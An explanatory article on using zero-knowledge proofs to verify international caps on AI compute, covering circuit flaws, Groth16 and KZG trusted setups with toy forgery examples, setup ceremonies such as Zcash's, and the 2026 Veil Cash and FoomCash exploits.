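# Trusted setups and software flaws in zero-knowledge proofs of compute limits

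## What does a zero-knowledge proof of a compute cap show, and what must be trusted?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers devised the idea in the 1980s, and over the past decade or so programmers have turned it into working software, much of it for cryptocurrencies, where it lets people pay each other without publishing the amounts. Some researchers now want to use it for agreements about artificial intelligence. States that fear the most powerful AI systems could cap the amount of computation, or compute, that each of them uses for AI. Each would then want to know that its rivals keep to the cap, but none would want to publish what goes on in its data centers. With a zero-knowledge proof, a state could show that its total is under the cap without revealing the figures.

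Such a proof is only as reliable as its public parameters and software. A flaw in either can let a state prove a false claim, and the privacy that makes the proof attractive then hides the fraud. Two such flaws in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, came to light in 2019 and 2026, and both made it possible to counterfeit coins.

### A cap, three facilities and one proof

Suppose a treaty allows each state 1,000 units of AI compute per quarter, where a unit is 10^24 arithmetic operations. About 129,000 Nvidia H100 chips running nonstop for ninety days would use that up, assuming 10^15 operations per second each, the rate used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a plan for checking rules on AI training. One state has three facilities, which used 310, 240 and 390 units this quarter, for a total of 940. The state declaring this total is the prover, the party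 that makes the proof, and the other states are the verifiers.

Before the first quarter, the parties write the statement to be proved as a circuit, a set of equations, called constraints, that the private data must satisfy. A setup step then turns the circuit into two sets of public parameters, a proving key for making proofs and a short verifying key for checking them.

At the end of the quarter, the state commits to its compute figures. For each facility, it feeds the figure and a fresh random number into a public scrambling function and publishes the result, called a commitment. Nobody can read the figure from the commitment, and the state cannot later substitute another figure. The random number is needed because compute figures are small. Without it, a rival could scramble every whole number from 0 to 1,000 and look for a match. In Shavit's plan, a developer hands over hashes (short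 fingerprints) of its training records and produces the records only later. Guessing is much less of a worry there, since nobody can run through all the possible records of a large training run.

Next the state runs the prover program. It supplies the public input, which is the cap and the three commitments, and the witness, which is the private data: 310, 240, 390 and the three random numbers. The program returns a proof of this claim:

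> The state knows figures c₁, c₂, c₃ and random numbers r₁, r₂, r₃ such that each published commitment Cᵢ equals Commit(cᵢ, rᵢ), each cᵢ is zero or more, and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 1,000.

The state sends the proof to the other parties as one short file. Verifiers don't need to exchange any further messages with the state, so they can all use the same file, and anyone can keep a copy for years. Each of the other states runs the verifier program on its own machines, with the verifying key, the public input and the file as inputs. The program outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one.

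The rivals have now seen three commitments, a file and the digit 1. They can tell from the number of commitments that there are three facilities. A single commitment to the whole list would hide that too. They cannot tell that the total was 940, because a total of 12 would have given them the same digit.

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a study of security flaws in a widely used family of short proofs called SNARKs, defines the properties the parties would rely on. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond its existence. A SNARK is secure against a prover with limited computing power, so the security margin needs to be wide when the prover owns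 some of the world's largest data centers.

### The layers underneath

These are properties of the mathematics, but a treaty would rely on a particular program and set of parameters. Chaliasos and colleagues, who argue against treating such proof systems as "just math", collected 141 actual vulnerabilities from reports between 2018 and 2024.

The written rule can cause problems before any software exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, says that a threshold can count total operations or operations per second, and that the agreement must specify which types of chip to track. The survey covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. If a treaty drew the same line, a state could run AI work on the omitted chips and truthfully prove that it had obeyed. The rule must also define "use". *Verifying International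 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, puts the utilization of an AI chip at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation. A cap on the operations that chips perform is therefore very different from a cap on the operations they could perform, and a vague text would let each state pick whichever suits it.

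The circuit has to express the rule in equations. Chaliasos and colleagues find that developers struggle to write circuits without vulnerabilities, partly because the work differs from ordinary programming. The programmer has to compute the right values and also write constraints that reject all the wrong ones, since a dishonest prover can skip the computation and supply other values. A circuit that lacks a needed constraint is under-constrained. Suppose the true figures are 310, 240 and 860, which total 1,410, and the programmer forgot to require that every figure be zero or more. If the circuit has a spare slot for a fourth facility, the state can enter minus 500 units there. The sum is then 910, and the verifier program outputs 1.

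Programmers usually write circuits in a special language, and a compiler translates this source code into the equations that the proof system uses. A faulty compiler can drop a constraint that the source code includes. A state can then cheat in the same way as with the forgotten constraint above, and rivals who read only the source code will not find the flaw.

Many proof systems generate their setup parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Verifiers can also load the wrong verifying key by mistake. Each key belongs to one circuit, so verifiers who load the key for an earlier draft of the circuit will check that draft's statement.

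The other states depend on the verifier program, which may accept a false proof if it skips a check. A faulty prover program cannot harm them in that way, because soundness has to hold against any prover program, including one that a cheating state writes itself. It can harm the state that runs it, though. It may leak the figures into the proof, or fail to produce a valid proof of a true statement, so that a compliant state looks like a violator. The ordinary code around the verifier program must also give it the right inputs. If that code takes the cap from the sender's message instead of from the treaty, a state can send a higher cap, such as 10,000, and prove that its total is below that. If the code does not check that the commitments are for the current quarter, last quarter's proof will pass again.

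Finally, the committed data must be trusted. A proof binds the state to the figures it entered, whether or not they are true. If the third facility used 860 units and the state commits to 390, the proof is still valid but the declaration is false. Baker and colleagues split the checking of declarations into separate tasks, including confirming that the declared work took place as described, that known data centers do no other work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A proof about a sum does none of these. Other tools have to supply the evidence, and they have limits too. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers raw evidence of compute use from the traffic of AI clusters but does not cover undeclared compute.

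Baker and colleagues judge a verification scheme by its weakest part, because a violator who wants to stay hidden will cheat where detection is least likely. The same reasoning applies here, since a cheating state needs only one flaw in one layer.

### Who gets hurt, and who would notice

If the privacy of the proof fails, the rivals learn the numbers 310, 240 and 390. The declaring state bears the loss, so it has every reason to look for such a leak and to stop using the software if it finds one. How much it loses depends on what the witness contains. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of how a company uses its compute as highly sensitive, because these would include its algorithms and the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces). They regard declarations of who owns which data centers as less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each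 other where their nuclear bases were. The three quarterly totals seem closer in sensitivity to data center ownership than to model weights, which weakens the case for accepting much risk of forgery to hide them.

A soundness failure harms everyone except the declaring state. Shavit models the prover in such agreements as a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. A soundness flaw would let the state break the cap and still appear compliant, so it has the strongest motive both to look for a flaw and to keep quiet about it.

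A forged proof may also leave no sign of cheating. If the true total were 1,410, the rivals would still hold three commitments, a file and the digit 1. An honest proof carries no information about the figures, so an investigator has nothing in the file to check against outside evidence, and a forged proof can look exactly like an honest one. If the fault lay only in the verifier program, the rivals could run their stored proofs through a corrected version, and the forged ones should fail. If the circuit lacked a constraint or someone had kept the secret used in the setup, rerunning the old file would only accept it again.

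Random inspection fails less completely than a proof system with an undiscovered soundness flaw. Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector would have to sample for a 90% chance of catching a large forbidden training run. If a state attempted four such runs and the chances of detection were independent, it would have a one in ten thousand chance of escaping every time. A state exploiting the soundness flaw would be no more likely to fail its hundredth quarterly proof than its first.

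### What proposals for AI agreements say

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of that work describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one actor that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. This nearly describes a zero-knowledge proof, but the more detailed plans mostly rely on other methods. The term "zero-knowledge" can also mislead, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "in a zero-knowledge way" for work in which an AI system reads sensitive data and releases only a harmless result, without any cryptographic proof.

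Shavit grants that zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a verifier trust a computation without seeing its inputs, but finds that in practice they cannot efficiently handle long sequences of training updates on models with billions of parameters. He instead proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that cannot communicate with the outside. He uses zero-knowledge proofs only to show that two hashed sets of model weights are a given distance apart.

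The objection that proofs need too much computation does not apply to the running example, which only adds three numbers and takes them as given. Proving that the numbers follow from what the chips actually did needs far more computation, and estimates of how much have begun to differ. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint of June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run has an overhead of about 500,000 times. They believe a different design could reduce the developer's burden to single-digit percentages. The developer would publish commitments to its data, starting weights and training procedure, devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, and the developer would then prove only steps that an auditor picks at random. The first use they propose is enforcing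 a compute threshold. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers. Nobody has confirmed the overhead estimates on a frontier training run.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes evaluation on isolated machines as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

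Baker and colleagues do not base any of their six layers of verification on zero-knowledge proofs. For confidentiality, they rely on trusted clusters and Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs only an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. Confidential Computing also has flaws. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

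The flaws that matter for a compute cap get uneven attention in this literature. Shavit discusses hostile firmware and tampering in the chip supply chain at length, but not setup secrets or errors in proof software. Baker and colleagues come closer, arguing in an appendix on implementation that a secure protocol is not enough and that everything from the verifier's software down to the hardware must be secure. Their remedies include open-source components, formal verification (machine-checked proofs that code meets its specification) and attacks by hired experts. All of this applies to proof software. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add much more code that must be correct, including a virtual machine that proves its own execution, a program that checks the training steps, and special routines for the arithmetic of AI chips.

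A zero-knowledge proof of a compute cap is still a proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that there is currently no technical way to check developers' claims about their training runs, and that the European Union's compute threshold of about 10^25 operations relies on self-reporting. The closest thing to a trial that Baker and colleagues describe is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

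## What could someone who kept the secret of a trusted setup do?

Someone who kept the secret numbers from a trusted setup could forge a proof for any state, but normally could not read the private figures behind other states' proofs. Reading those figures would take a different kind of tampering, which the declaring state can check for on its own.

### A check at a hidden point

The secret numbers make short proofs possible. A circuit can have millions of constraints, and a verifier could not check them one by one without seeing the witness. Groth16, a widely used proof system, combines them into one equation between polynomials. If the witness satisfies every constraint, the two sides are the same polynomial. If it violates even one, they are different polynomials, which agree at no more than n points if their degree is n or less. The verifier therefore needs to compare the two sides at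 only one point, as long as the prover could not know that point in advance.

In arithmetic modulo 97, only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that X² equals a different polynomial of degree two or less. The two agree at no more than two of the 97 points, so a test at a random point catches the prover at least 95 times in 97. But a prover who knows that the test will be at 40 can offer 40X, which equals X² there. Real systems use a prime of about 2^256 instead of 97, so even with polynomials of degree 2^28, a prover who has to guess the test point succeeds with a probability of about 2^-228.

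A verifier who could exchange messages with the prover would wait until the prover had fixed its polynomials and then name a point. A Groth16 proof is a single file, so whoever runs the setup picks the point x in advance and hides it. They publish 1, x, x² and so on, scrambled as points on an elliptic curve. The number n becomes n·G, where G is a standard starting point, and nobody knows a practical way to get n back. People can still add scrambled numbers and multiply them by ordinary ones, which is all a prover needs to work out the scrambled value of a polynomial at x. They cannot multiply two scrambled numbers together, so they cannot get from scrambled x to scrambled x². Fuchsbauer (2018), in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, notes that there is no known way to make even the first three entries of the list without knowing the secret. A person, or a group acting together, therefore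 has to handle x and then destroy it.

### A forged Groth16 proof

Groth (2016), in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, introduced the system. A proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C, and the verifier makes one check:

> e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

The function e is a pairing. It takes two scrambled numbers and returns their product in another scrambled form, which nobody can feed back into e for a second multiplication. Multiplying two such results adds the numbers inside them. For the numbers inside, the check therefore becomes:

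> A·B = α·β + L·γ + C·δ

This C is part of the proof and has nothing to do with the commitments C₁, C₂ and C₃ to the facilities' figures.

| Symbol | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | The proof | Carry the witness, each with a random mask |
| C | The proof | Carries the private part of the witness and balances the equation |
| L | The verifier computes it from the public input and the verifying key | Encodes the public statement, here the cap and the three commitments |
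| α, β | The setup | Force the prover to use the same witness values in A, B and C |
| γ, δ | The setup | Keep the public part and the private part separate, so that a prover cannot shift anything between them |

The setup secrets are the numbers α, β, γ and δ, and the hidden point x. The verifying key contains them only in scrambled form.

An honest prover builds A from α, the witness and a mask, and builds B the same way from β. Their product contains unwanted terms in α and β. The published parameters include pieces, divided by δ, from which the prover can build a C that cancels those terms. This works only if the prover uses the same witness values throughout and those values satisfy every constraint. To prove a false statement, a prover would need an unpublished piece that they cannot make without knowing some of the secrets.

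A forger who has the secrets skips all of this. Suppose a state has committed to figures that total 1,410 units. Let L = 20 stand for the false statement that they come to no more than 1,000, and let the setup secrets be α = 5, β = 7, γ = 3 and δ = 11, again modulo 97. The forger picks any two numbers for A and B, say 2 and 9, and solves the equation for C:

> C = (A·B − α·β − L·γ) / δ = (18 − 35 − 60) / 11 = −77 / 11 = −7

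Modulo 97, −7 is the same as 90. The verifier gets 2 · 9 = 18 on the left and 35 + 60 + 990 = 1,085 on the right. Since 1,085 is 11 · 97 + 18, the two sides match and the program outputs 1. The forger never used a witness, and could have done the same for any other value of L.

Groth's paper uses this procedure to show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness. Cryptographers show this by describing a simulator, an algorithm that knows the setup secrets and produces convincing proofs without any witness. If nobody can tell its output from real proofs, then real proofs cannot reveal anything about the witness. Groth's simulator picks A and B at random and solves for C. In an honest proof, the masks also make A and B uniformly random, and the equation then leaves only one possible C. The two kinds of proof therefore have exactly the same distribution, and even a person who knows all the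 setup secrets cannot tell them apart. The privacy argument needs the simulator only for true statements, but its formula works just as well for false ones, so the scheme's design lets anyone who knows the setup secrets forge proofs.

A forger does not need all five secrets. Fuchsbauer gives a simulator that uses only x and δ, and the equation shows that γ and δ are also enough. The forger copies the scrambled α and β from the verifying key and uses them as A and B, so that A·B cancels α·β. This leaves L·γ + C·δ = 0. With the numbers above, C = 21, since 60 + 231 = 3 × 97.

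If γ and δ are equal, the forger needs no secret, because C is then −L. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two cryptocurrency services that left them equal. Both had used snarkjs, a popular program for Groth16, which gives γ and δ the same placeholder value until someone runs the last step of the setup, and neither had run that step. An attacker emptied Veil, a pool for private payments, by making 29 forged withdrawals of 0.1 ether in one transaction. At Foom, a lottery, friendly hackers used the same forgery to move out about $1.4 million before a thief could. A flaw found in 2018 in Zcash's first proof system also let a forger do without the secret.

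zkSecurity, which audits this kind of software, admits that it could have missed the mistake in a client's system, since audits often leave out the deployment. Yet anyone can find it by comparing two entries in the verifying key. A treaty's verifiers could do that in a minute, but they have no similar test for whether somebody still has the secrets, because the published parameters are the same either way.

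### KZG commitments and setups that serve many circuits

Many newer proof systems confine the setup's secret to one component, a commitment to a polynomial. The best-known version, KZG, comes from *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010). The setup again publishes the scrambled powers of a hidden number, here τ. To commit to a polynomial φ, the prover publishes K, the scrambled value of φ(τ). To show later that φ(z) = y, the prover divides φ(X) − y by X − z and publishes the scrambled value of the quotient at τ. The division leaves no remainder exactly when φ(z) = y.

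Someone who knows τ can skip the polynomial division and divide by the plain number τ − z. For any false value y′, the forged opening is:

> W = (K − y′·G) / (τ − z)

For example, let τ = 10 and φ(X) = 3X + 2, so that K hides 32. The true value at z = 4 is 14. To claim y′ = 50 instead, the forger computes W = (32 − 50) / (10 − 4) = −3. The verifier checks that W · (τ − z) equals K − y′, and the forgery passes because −3 · 6 = 32 − 50. Kate and colleagues call the secret a trapdoor. They assign the setup to a trusted authority, which may be a group, and note that nobody needs the secret afterwards.

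In proof systems such as PLONK and Sonic, the prover commits to polynomials that contain the witness and opens them at points it could not choose. A forger who knows τ can open them to whatever values satisfy the verifier's equations. If the states also used KZG to commit to their compute figures, a state could put the figures for facilities 1, 2 and 3 into one polynomial as its values at 1, 2 and 3. A state that knew τ could then wait until inspectors had visited the third facility and open the commitment at 3 to whatever number they had found.

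Groth16 needs a setup for each circuit because its parameters contain the circuit's polynomials, divided by γ and δ. According to zkSecurity, this setup usually has two phases. The first produces the scrambled powers of the hidden point, which many circuits can share, and the second produces the parameters for one circuit. KZG parameters contain only the powers, so a proof system built on them can use one universal setup for every circuit up to a maximum size. Anyone can repeat the public calculation that produces the verifying key for a new circuit.

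Raising the treaty's cap from 1,000 to 1,200 would need no new setup under either kind of setup, because the cap is a public input. Adding a fourth commitment or a separate limit for another type of chip would change the circuit, so under Groth16 the parties would have to run the second phase again. Each run gives someone a new chance to keep a secret. A universal setup gives only one such chance, but whoever kept that secret could forge proofs for every circuit that uses the setup, including circuits for other treaties and for commercial software.

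States might also distrust a universal setup that strangers ran years earlier. KZG parameters reduce this problem because anyone can update them. *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*, an introduction to the scheme, describes an update in which a participant picks a random number Δ and multiplies the i-th entry in the list of parameters by Δ to the power i. This changes the hidden number from τ to τ·Δ, so someone who knows only τ can no longer forge proofs.

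### Parameters rigged against the prover

Whoever runs a setup can also choose parameters that make honest proofs leak secret information. Fuchsbauer recounts a case in which a seller offered the solution to a Sudoku puzzle for Bitcoin. The seller proved to the buyer that an encrypted file contained the solution, and the buyer would then pay for the key. The buyer generated the parameters, which seemed safe because it prevented the seller from cheating. Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo showed that a buyer could rig the parameters and learn something about the solution from the proof before paying.

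In Groth16, the mask in A is a random number multiplied by δ. If δ is 11, the mask is equally likely to be any of the 97 remainders, so A reveals nothing about the witness. If the person running the setup chose δ = 0, the mask would always be zero and A would be a fixed function of the private data. A rival that also rigged the other parameters could try to make A depend on one facility's figure alone. If that worked, the rival could find the figure in at most 1,001 guesses.

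Governments have supplied rigged parameters before. *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) gives the example of Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency that became an American and an international standard. It relied on two public curve points, and anyone who knew the number linking them could predict its output. The agency answered early suspicions by saying it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the generator was part of a systematic effort to subvert standards.

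Bellare and colleagues prove that no proof system can have ordinary zero knowledge and also remain sound when an attacker writes the parameters, unless the statements are so simple that verifiers can check them without a proof. Zero knowledge requires a simulator, and an attacker can run the simulator's version of the setup, keep the secret and forge proofs. So no improved version of Groth16 could keep its privacy and also remain sound when a cheating prover makes the parameters.

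They also prove that a system can be sound under honest parameters and stay zero-knowledge, and so private, even under rigged ones. Their construction relies on the strong assumption that nobody can produce certain sets of related curve points without knowing a number that links them.

Even if the attacker chooses the parameters, a proof system can be sound and still provide a weaker form of privacy called witness indistinguishability. If several witnesses would prove the same statement, the verifier cannot tell which one the prover used. This protects nothing for a Sudoku with a single solution, but it may be enough for the compute cap. Kate and colleagues describe Pedersen commitments, which combine a figure with a random number so that any commitment could contain any figure. If the states used these, the figures 310, 240 and 390 would be one witness for the three commitments, and every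 other allowed set of figures would be another. A proof that did not reveal which witness the state used would hide the figures completely. The known constructions of this kind make proofs that grow with the circuit, which is tolerable for a sum of three numbers but not for a record of everything the chips did.

A careful prover can protect itself without any change to Groth16. Fuchsbauer shows that, before making its first proof, the prover can use pairings to test whether the parameters have the right structure. It checks that none of α, β, γ and δ is zero, that each entry in the list of powers is the previous one multiplied by the same hidden number, and that the remaining entries fit the circuit's equations. If every test passes, the proof elements A and B are uniformly random whatever the witness is, even if the person who ran the setup was malicious and still has every secret.

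Groth16 proofs under tested parameters are therefore witness-indistinguishable without any unproven assumption. Full zero knowledge requires assuming that nobody can produce the scrambled values of 1, x and x² without knowing x. The prover runs the tests only once for each set of parameters, and Groth16 needs no changes. The older system behind the Sudoku sale needs four more curve points for its prover to run similar tests.

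### Forgers and spies among the treaty parties

If all the states use one set of Groth16 parameters for their quarterly proofs, any state that has the secrets can forge proofs to hide its own violations or an ally's. It would gain little from forging a proof in a rival's name, since the proof could only make the rival look compliant. If someone published the secrets, no one could trust proofs made with those parameters.

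With Groth16, the setup secrets would not help their holder learn the hidden values 310, 240 and 390. Groth's definition of zero knowledge requires that a proof reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even to an attacker who has the setup secrets. A spy would need malformed parameters, and the declaring state would find those by running Fuchsbauer's tests with its own software. Bellare and colleagues note that in some other proof systems, the setup secret lets its holder extract the witness from honest proofs, so the parties should ask about this before they choose a system.

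The other states can run the same tests, which would also show whether the verifying key belongs to the agreed circuit and so rule out the mix-up with an earlier draft. But the tests protect privacy, not soundness. A state that ran the setup correctly and kept the secrets would pass all of them. The parameters of Veil and Foom would also pass, because none of the tests compares γ with δ.

The states could avoid the problem of a shared secret by copying the Sudoku sale and adding the tests it lacked. Each verifying state would run its own Groth16 setup for the agreed circuit. The declaring state would test each set of parameters, then make a separate proof for each verifying state, all about the same three commitments. A verifying state that kept its setup secrets could use them only to forge proofs that it alone would accept. The declaring state could not forge a proof for a verifying state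 unless it stole that state's secrets.

Having each state run the setup for the proofs it receives would work well between two rivals. With twenty parties, each state would have to make nineteen proofs per quarter, which would take little compute if each proof covered a sum of three numbers but a lot if it covered a whole training run. A proof made for one state would also not convince the others, since the state that ran the setup could have forged it, perhaps to help an ally. If the parties want a single proof that convinces everyone, they need shared parameters, and no single state can be allowed to learn the secret.

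## How well does a setup ceremony protect against that?

In a setup ceremony, several people build one set of parameters together without any of them learning the secret behind it. The ceremony prevents forgery if at least one participant picked a random number, kept it private and destroyed it. A state that takes part can meet this condition itself, but a state that doesn't has to trust that one of the participants did.

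### Passing the list from hand to hand

KZG needs only the scrambled powers of one hidden number τ. Suppose a list of three entries, in arithmetic modulo 97, starts at τ = 1, which everybody knows. Ana, Ben and Carla take turns updating it. Each picks a private random number from 1 to 96, multiplies the second entry by it and the third by its square, publishes the new list and destroys the number.

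| Turn | Private number | τ afterwards | The list, before scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1, 5, 25 |
| Ben | 8 | 40 | 1, 40, 48 |
| Carla | 3 | 23 | 1, 23, 44 |

The participants themselves see only the scrambled entries.

Suppose Ana and Carla secretly keep their numbers and pool them. They know that τ is 15 times Ben's number modulo 97. Each possible value of Ben's number, from 1 to 96, gives a different value of τ, so they learn nothing about τ from their own numbers. They could try all 96 candidates against the published list, but with a prime of about 2^256 that search is infeasible, at least without a large quantum computer. NCC Group, a security company, likewise says that one participant has to make an honest contribution and delete its secret part.

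Carla goes last, so she might try to discard the other numbers and publish a fresh list built on τ = 7. To stop this, the rules require each participant to publish their number in scrambled form and prove that they know it. Anyone can then use a pairing to check that the old τ times the participant's number equals the new τ. For Ben, the check is 5 · 8 = 40. To pass with τ = 7, Carla would need a number d for which 40 · d = 7. Dividing 7 by that d gives 40, so she could know d only if she already knew the secret that Ana and Ben had built up.

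The lists and proofs form a public transcript, and anyone can repeat all the checks on it. Ben also has to check that it includes his own contribution. The coordinator could have ignored him and handed Ana's list to Carla, and the transcript would still look valid.

Carla can also influence the result without breaking a rule, by trying a thousand numbers in private and publishing the list she likes best. That does not tell her τ, but the final list is no longer uniformly random. *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) therefore proposes a protocol that ends with a random beacon, a public value that nobody could predict when Carla took her turn, such as the result of a later lottery draw. Someone multiplies this value into the list. It adds no secrecy, since everybody knows it. According to Bingol's *Multi-party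 Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*, a later design from *Snarky Ceremonies* does not use a beacon.

### Why Groth16 needs two phases

A Groth16 ceremony has one round for each of the setup's two phases. In phase 1, also called Powers of Tau, the participants multiply in private numbers for x, α and β. Anyone can then combine the results with the circuit's public polynomials, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. In phase 2, a group of participants builds up δ for this one circuit and divides the private pieces of the parameters by it. Phase 2 takes little enough computation for any number of people to join, according to *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* by Electric Coin Company, the company behind Zcash.

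Each phase needs at least one honest participant of its own, however many the other phase had. In snarkjs, phase 2 changes δ but leaves γ at its public placeholder value, so a person who collected every private number from phase 2 would know both and could forge proofs. A person who collected every private number from phase 1 could forge them too. That person would know x, α and β, and could remove them from the published pieces, which also contain a division by δ, until only a scrambled 1/δ remained. That is enough to compute C.

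### Six people in October 2016

Zcash launched on 28 October 2016 with parameters that six people had made the previous weekend, on 22 and 23 October. Zooko Wilcox, who ran Electric Coin Company and organized the ceremony, describes it in the company's *The Design of the Ceremony*. The six were Wilcox, the computer scientist Andrew Miller, Peter Van Valkenburgh, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, Derek Hinch of NCC Group, and a person Wilcox called John Dobbertin. The public learned only in April 2022 that Dobbertin was Edward Snowden (Locke, 2022).

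Each participant in the Zcash ceremony bought a new computer, removed its wireless parts and never connected it to a network. They carried messages between this machine and an online one on write-once discs, so that an investigator could later see what had gone in. They published a chain of hashes of all the messages and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain. *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, in IEEE Spectrum, is by a reporter who sat with Wilcox and watched the team smash the memory chips and burn them in a fire pit. Todd ran his computation on a computer in a foil-lined box while driving across Canada, then burned the computer with a propane torch.

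Todd criticized the ceremony because all six machines ran identical software, and he knew of no independent audit of the process that turned its source code into the program on the discs. He considered that a single point of failure that cancelled the benefit of having six participants. He later took down his account of the event until somebody answered his questions about that process. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, told IEEE Spectrum that only the secret numbers should have to be kept secret. Wilcox had also kept the software, the date and the names secret. This made it harder for an attacker to prepare, but it left the review of the code to a handful of people inside the company.

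NCC Group tried to break into a copy of its own station. Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* reports that one attack partly worked, by reading some of the test machine's memory directly through a hardware port such as FireWire. NCC Group found no sign that anyone had tampered with the station it used in the ceremony. Early examinations did not explain why the reporter's phone began playing audio from the participants' video call, which she had not joined. Eran Tromer, one of the inventors of Zcash's protocol, thought it extremely unlikely that a phone lying several feet away could have picked up the secret.

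No evidence could prove to an outsider that the secret was destroyed. Wilcox concedes that the six participants could have staged everything, including the video, and kept the secret. He picked people he trusted personally, and he accepts that strangers may want more than his word.

### Later ceremonies with more participants

The small number of participants was itself a weakness, as critics said at the time (CoinDesk, 2017). Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* explains that the number was small because the 2016 method did not scale. The method also tolerated no dropouts, so participants avoided unusual precautions that might have interrupted the ceremony, and they had to guard their secret numbers until it ended. The method of Bowe and colleagues lets a participant contribute at any time and then leave.

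Zcash used the new method for its Sapling upgrade. Phase 1 ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and accepted 87 contributions. Phase 2 opened in May 2018, closed in early August and accepted more than 90. The organizers' final count is a better source than CoinDesk's report from the first month, which put the number at "hundreds or thousands of people". Nearly 200 people helped, including developers and reviewers.

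The precautions now differed from person to person. Participants used many kinds of hardware and operating systems, and many destroyed their machines afterwards. Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used its decay to generate random numbers. Filippo Valsorda wrote his own version of the ceremony program in another programming language. This answers much of Todd's objection, because a backdoor in the official program could not have compromised his number. The organizers applied a random beacon in both phases. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (ebfull and jasondavies, 2018) provides the transcript of phase 1 and a tool for checking it. Phase 2 had a similar tool, which prints a hash for each contribution so that participants can confirm that theirs is in the final parameters.

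Ethereum, a blockchain, held a public ceremony for KZG parameters in 2023. The transcript is 242 megabytes, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), and people can check it on the ceremony's website or with a separate program. Contributors who logged in with an Ethereum address could claim a commemorative token, and they claimed more than 76,000. One person can own several addresses, so the number of people who claimed tokens may be smaller.

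Miller, quoted by CoinDesk, argued for large ceremonies because with enough participants "it becomes implausible that all of them could be compromised." This assumes that the participants fail independently. If 10,000 people contribute through the same web page and its owner has rigged it, they protect an outsider no more than one participant would. One person with homemade software adds more protection than thousands who use the same page. Valsorda's single contribution is a better reason to trust phase 1 of Sapling than the other 86 would be if they had all been made with the same program.

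### Veil Cash and FoomCash skipped phase 2

Most discussion of ceremonies is about participants who keep their secret numbers, but the forgeries at Veil Cash and FoomCash in February 2026 were possible because the operators had skipped phase 2.

Both services still used the snarkjs placeholder, the standard point G, for γ and δ, which made both values 1. In the toy example, α = 5, β = 7 and L = 20. A forger copies A = 5 and B = 7 from the verifying key and sets C = −20, which is 77 modulo 97. The verifier computes 5 · 7 = 35 on the left and 35 + 20 + 77 = 132 on the right, which is also 35 modulo 97, so the two sides match. Honest proofs also pass under such a key, so ordinary use and testing would never have revealed the flaw.

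Sources disagree about the damage. The attack on Veil Cash on 20 or 21 February took 2.9 ether, about $5,700, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks such services. Rekt News' *Default Settings* adds that a security team rescued another 2.025 ether and that the attacker later returned the stolen ether, so nobody lost money. The 5 ether in zkSecurity's summary is probably the sum of the two amounts. Halborn, a security company, puts the loss at about $427,000, which cannot be right because Veil Cash never held more than about $65,000, according to DefiLlama.

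FoomCash was exploited next, on 26 February. zkSecurity and Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* both put the number of tokens taken at about 24.3 trillion, but estimates of their dollar value vary. zkSecurity's early estimate was $1.4 million to $1.5 million, and QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) put it at about $1.6 million. Rekt News' figure of $2.26 million is the best available because it is based on what FoomCash itself reported on 1 March, after the settlement. Of that sum, the security firm Decurity returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee. Another hacker kept about $320,000 as a prize, so FoomCash lost about $420,000.

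Since June 2025, FoomCash had offered about $500,000 in tokens to anyone who could take them. Anyone could have won the prize by noticing that two entries in a public key were identical, but nobody did for eight months. Then somebody published an explanation of the Veil attack, and two people emptied FoomCash within days. The parties to a treaty could not count on outsiders to find such a mistake just because it was easy to find.

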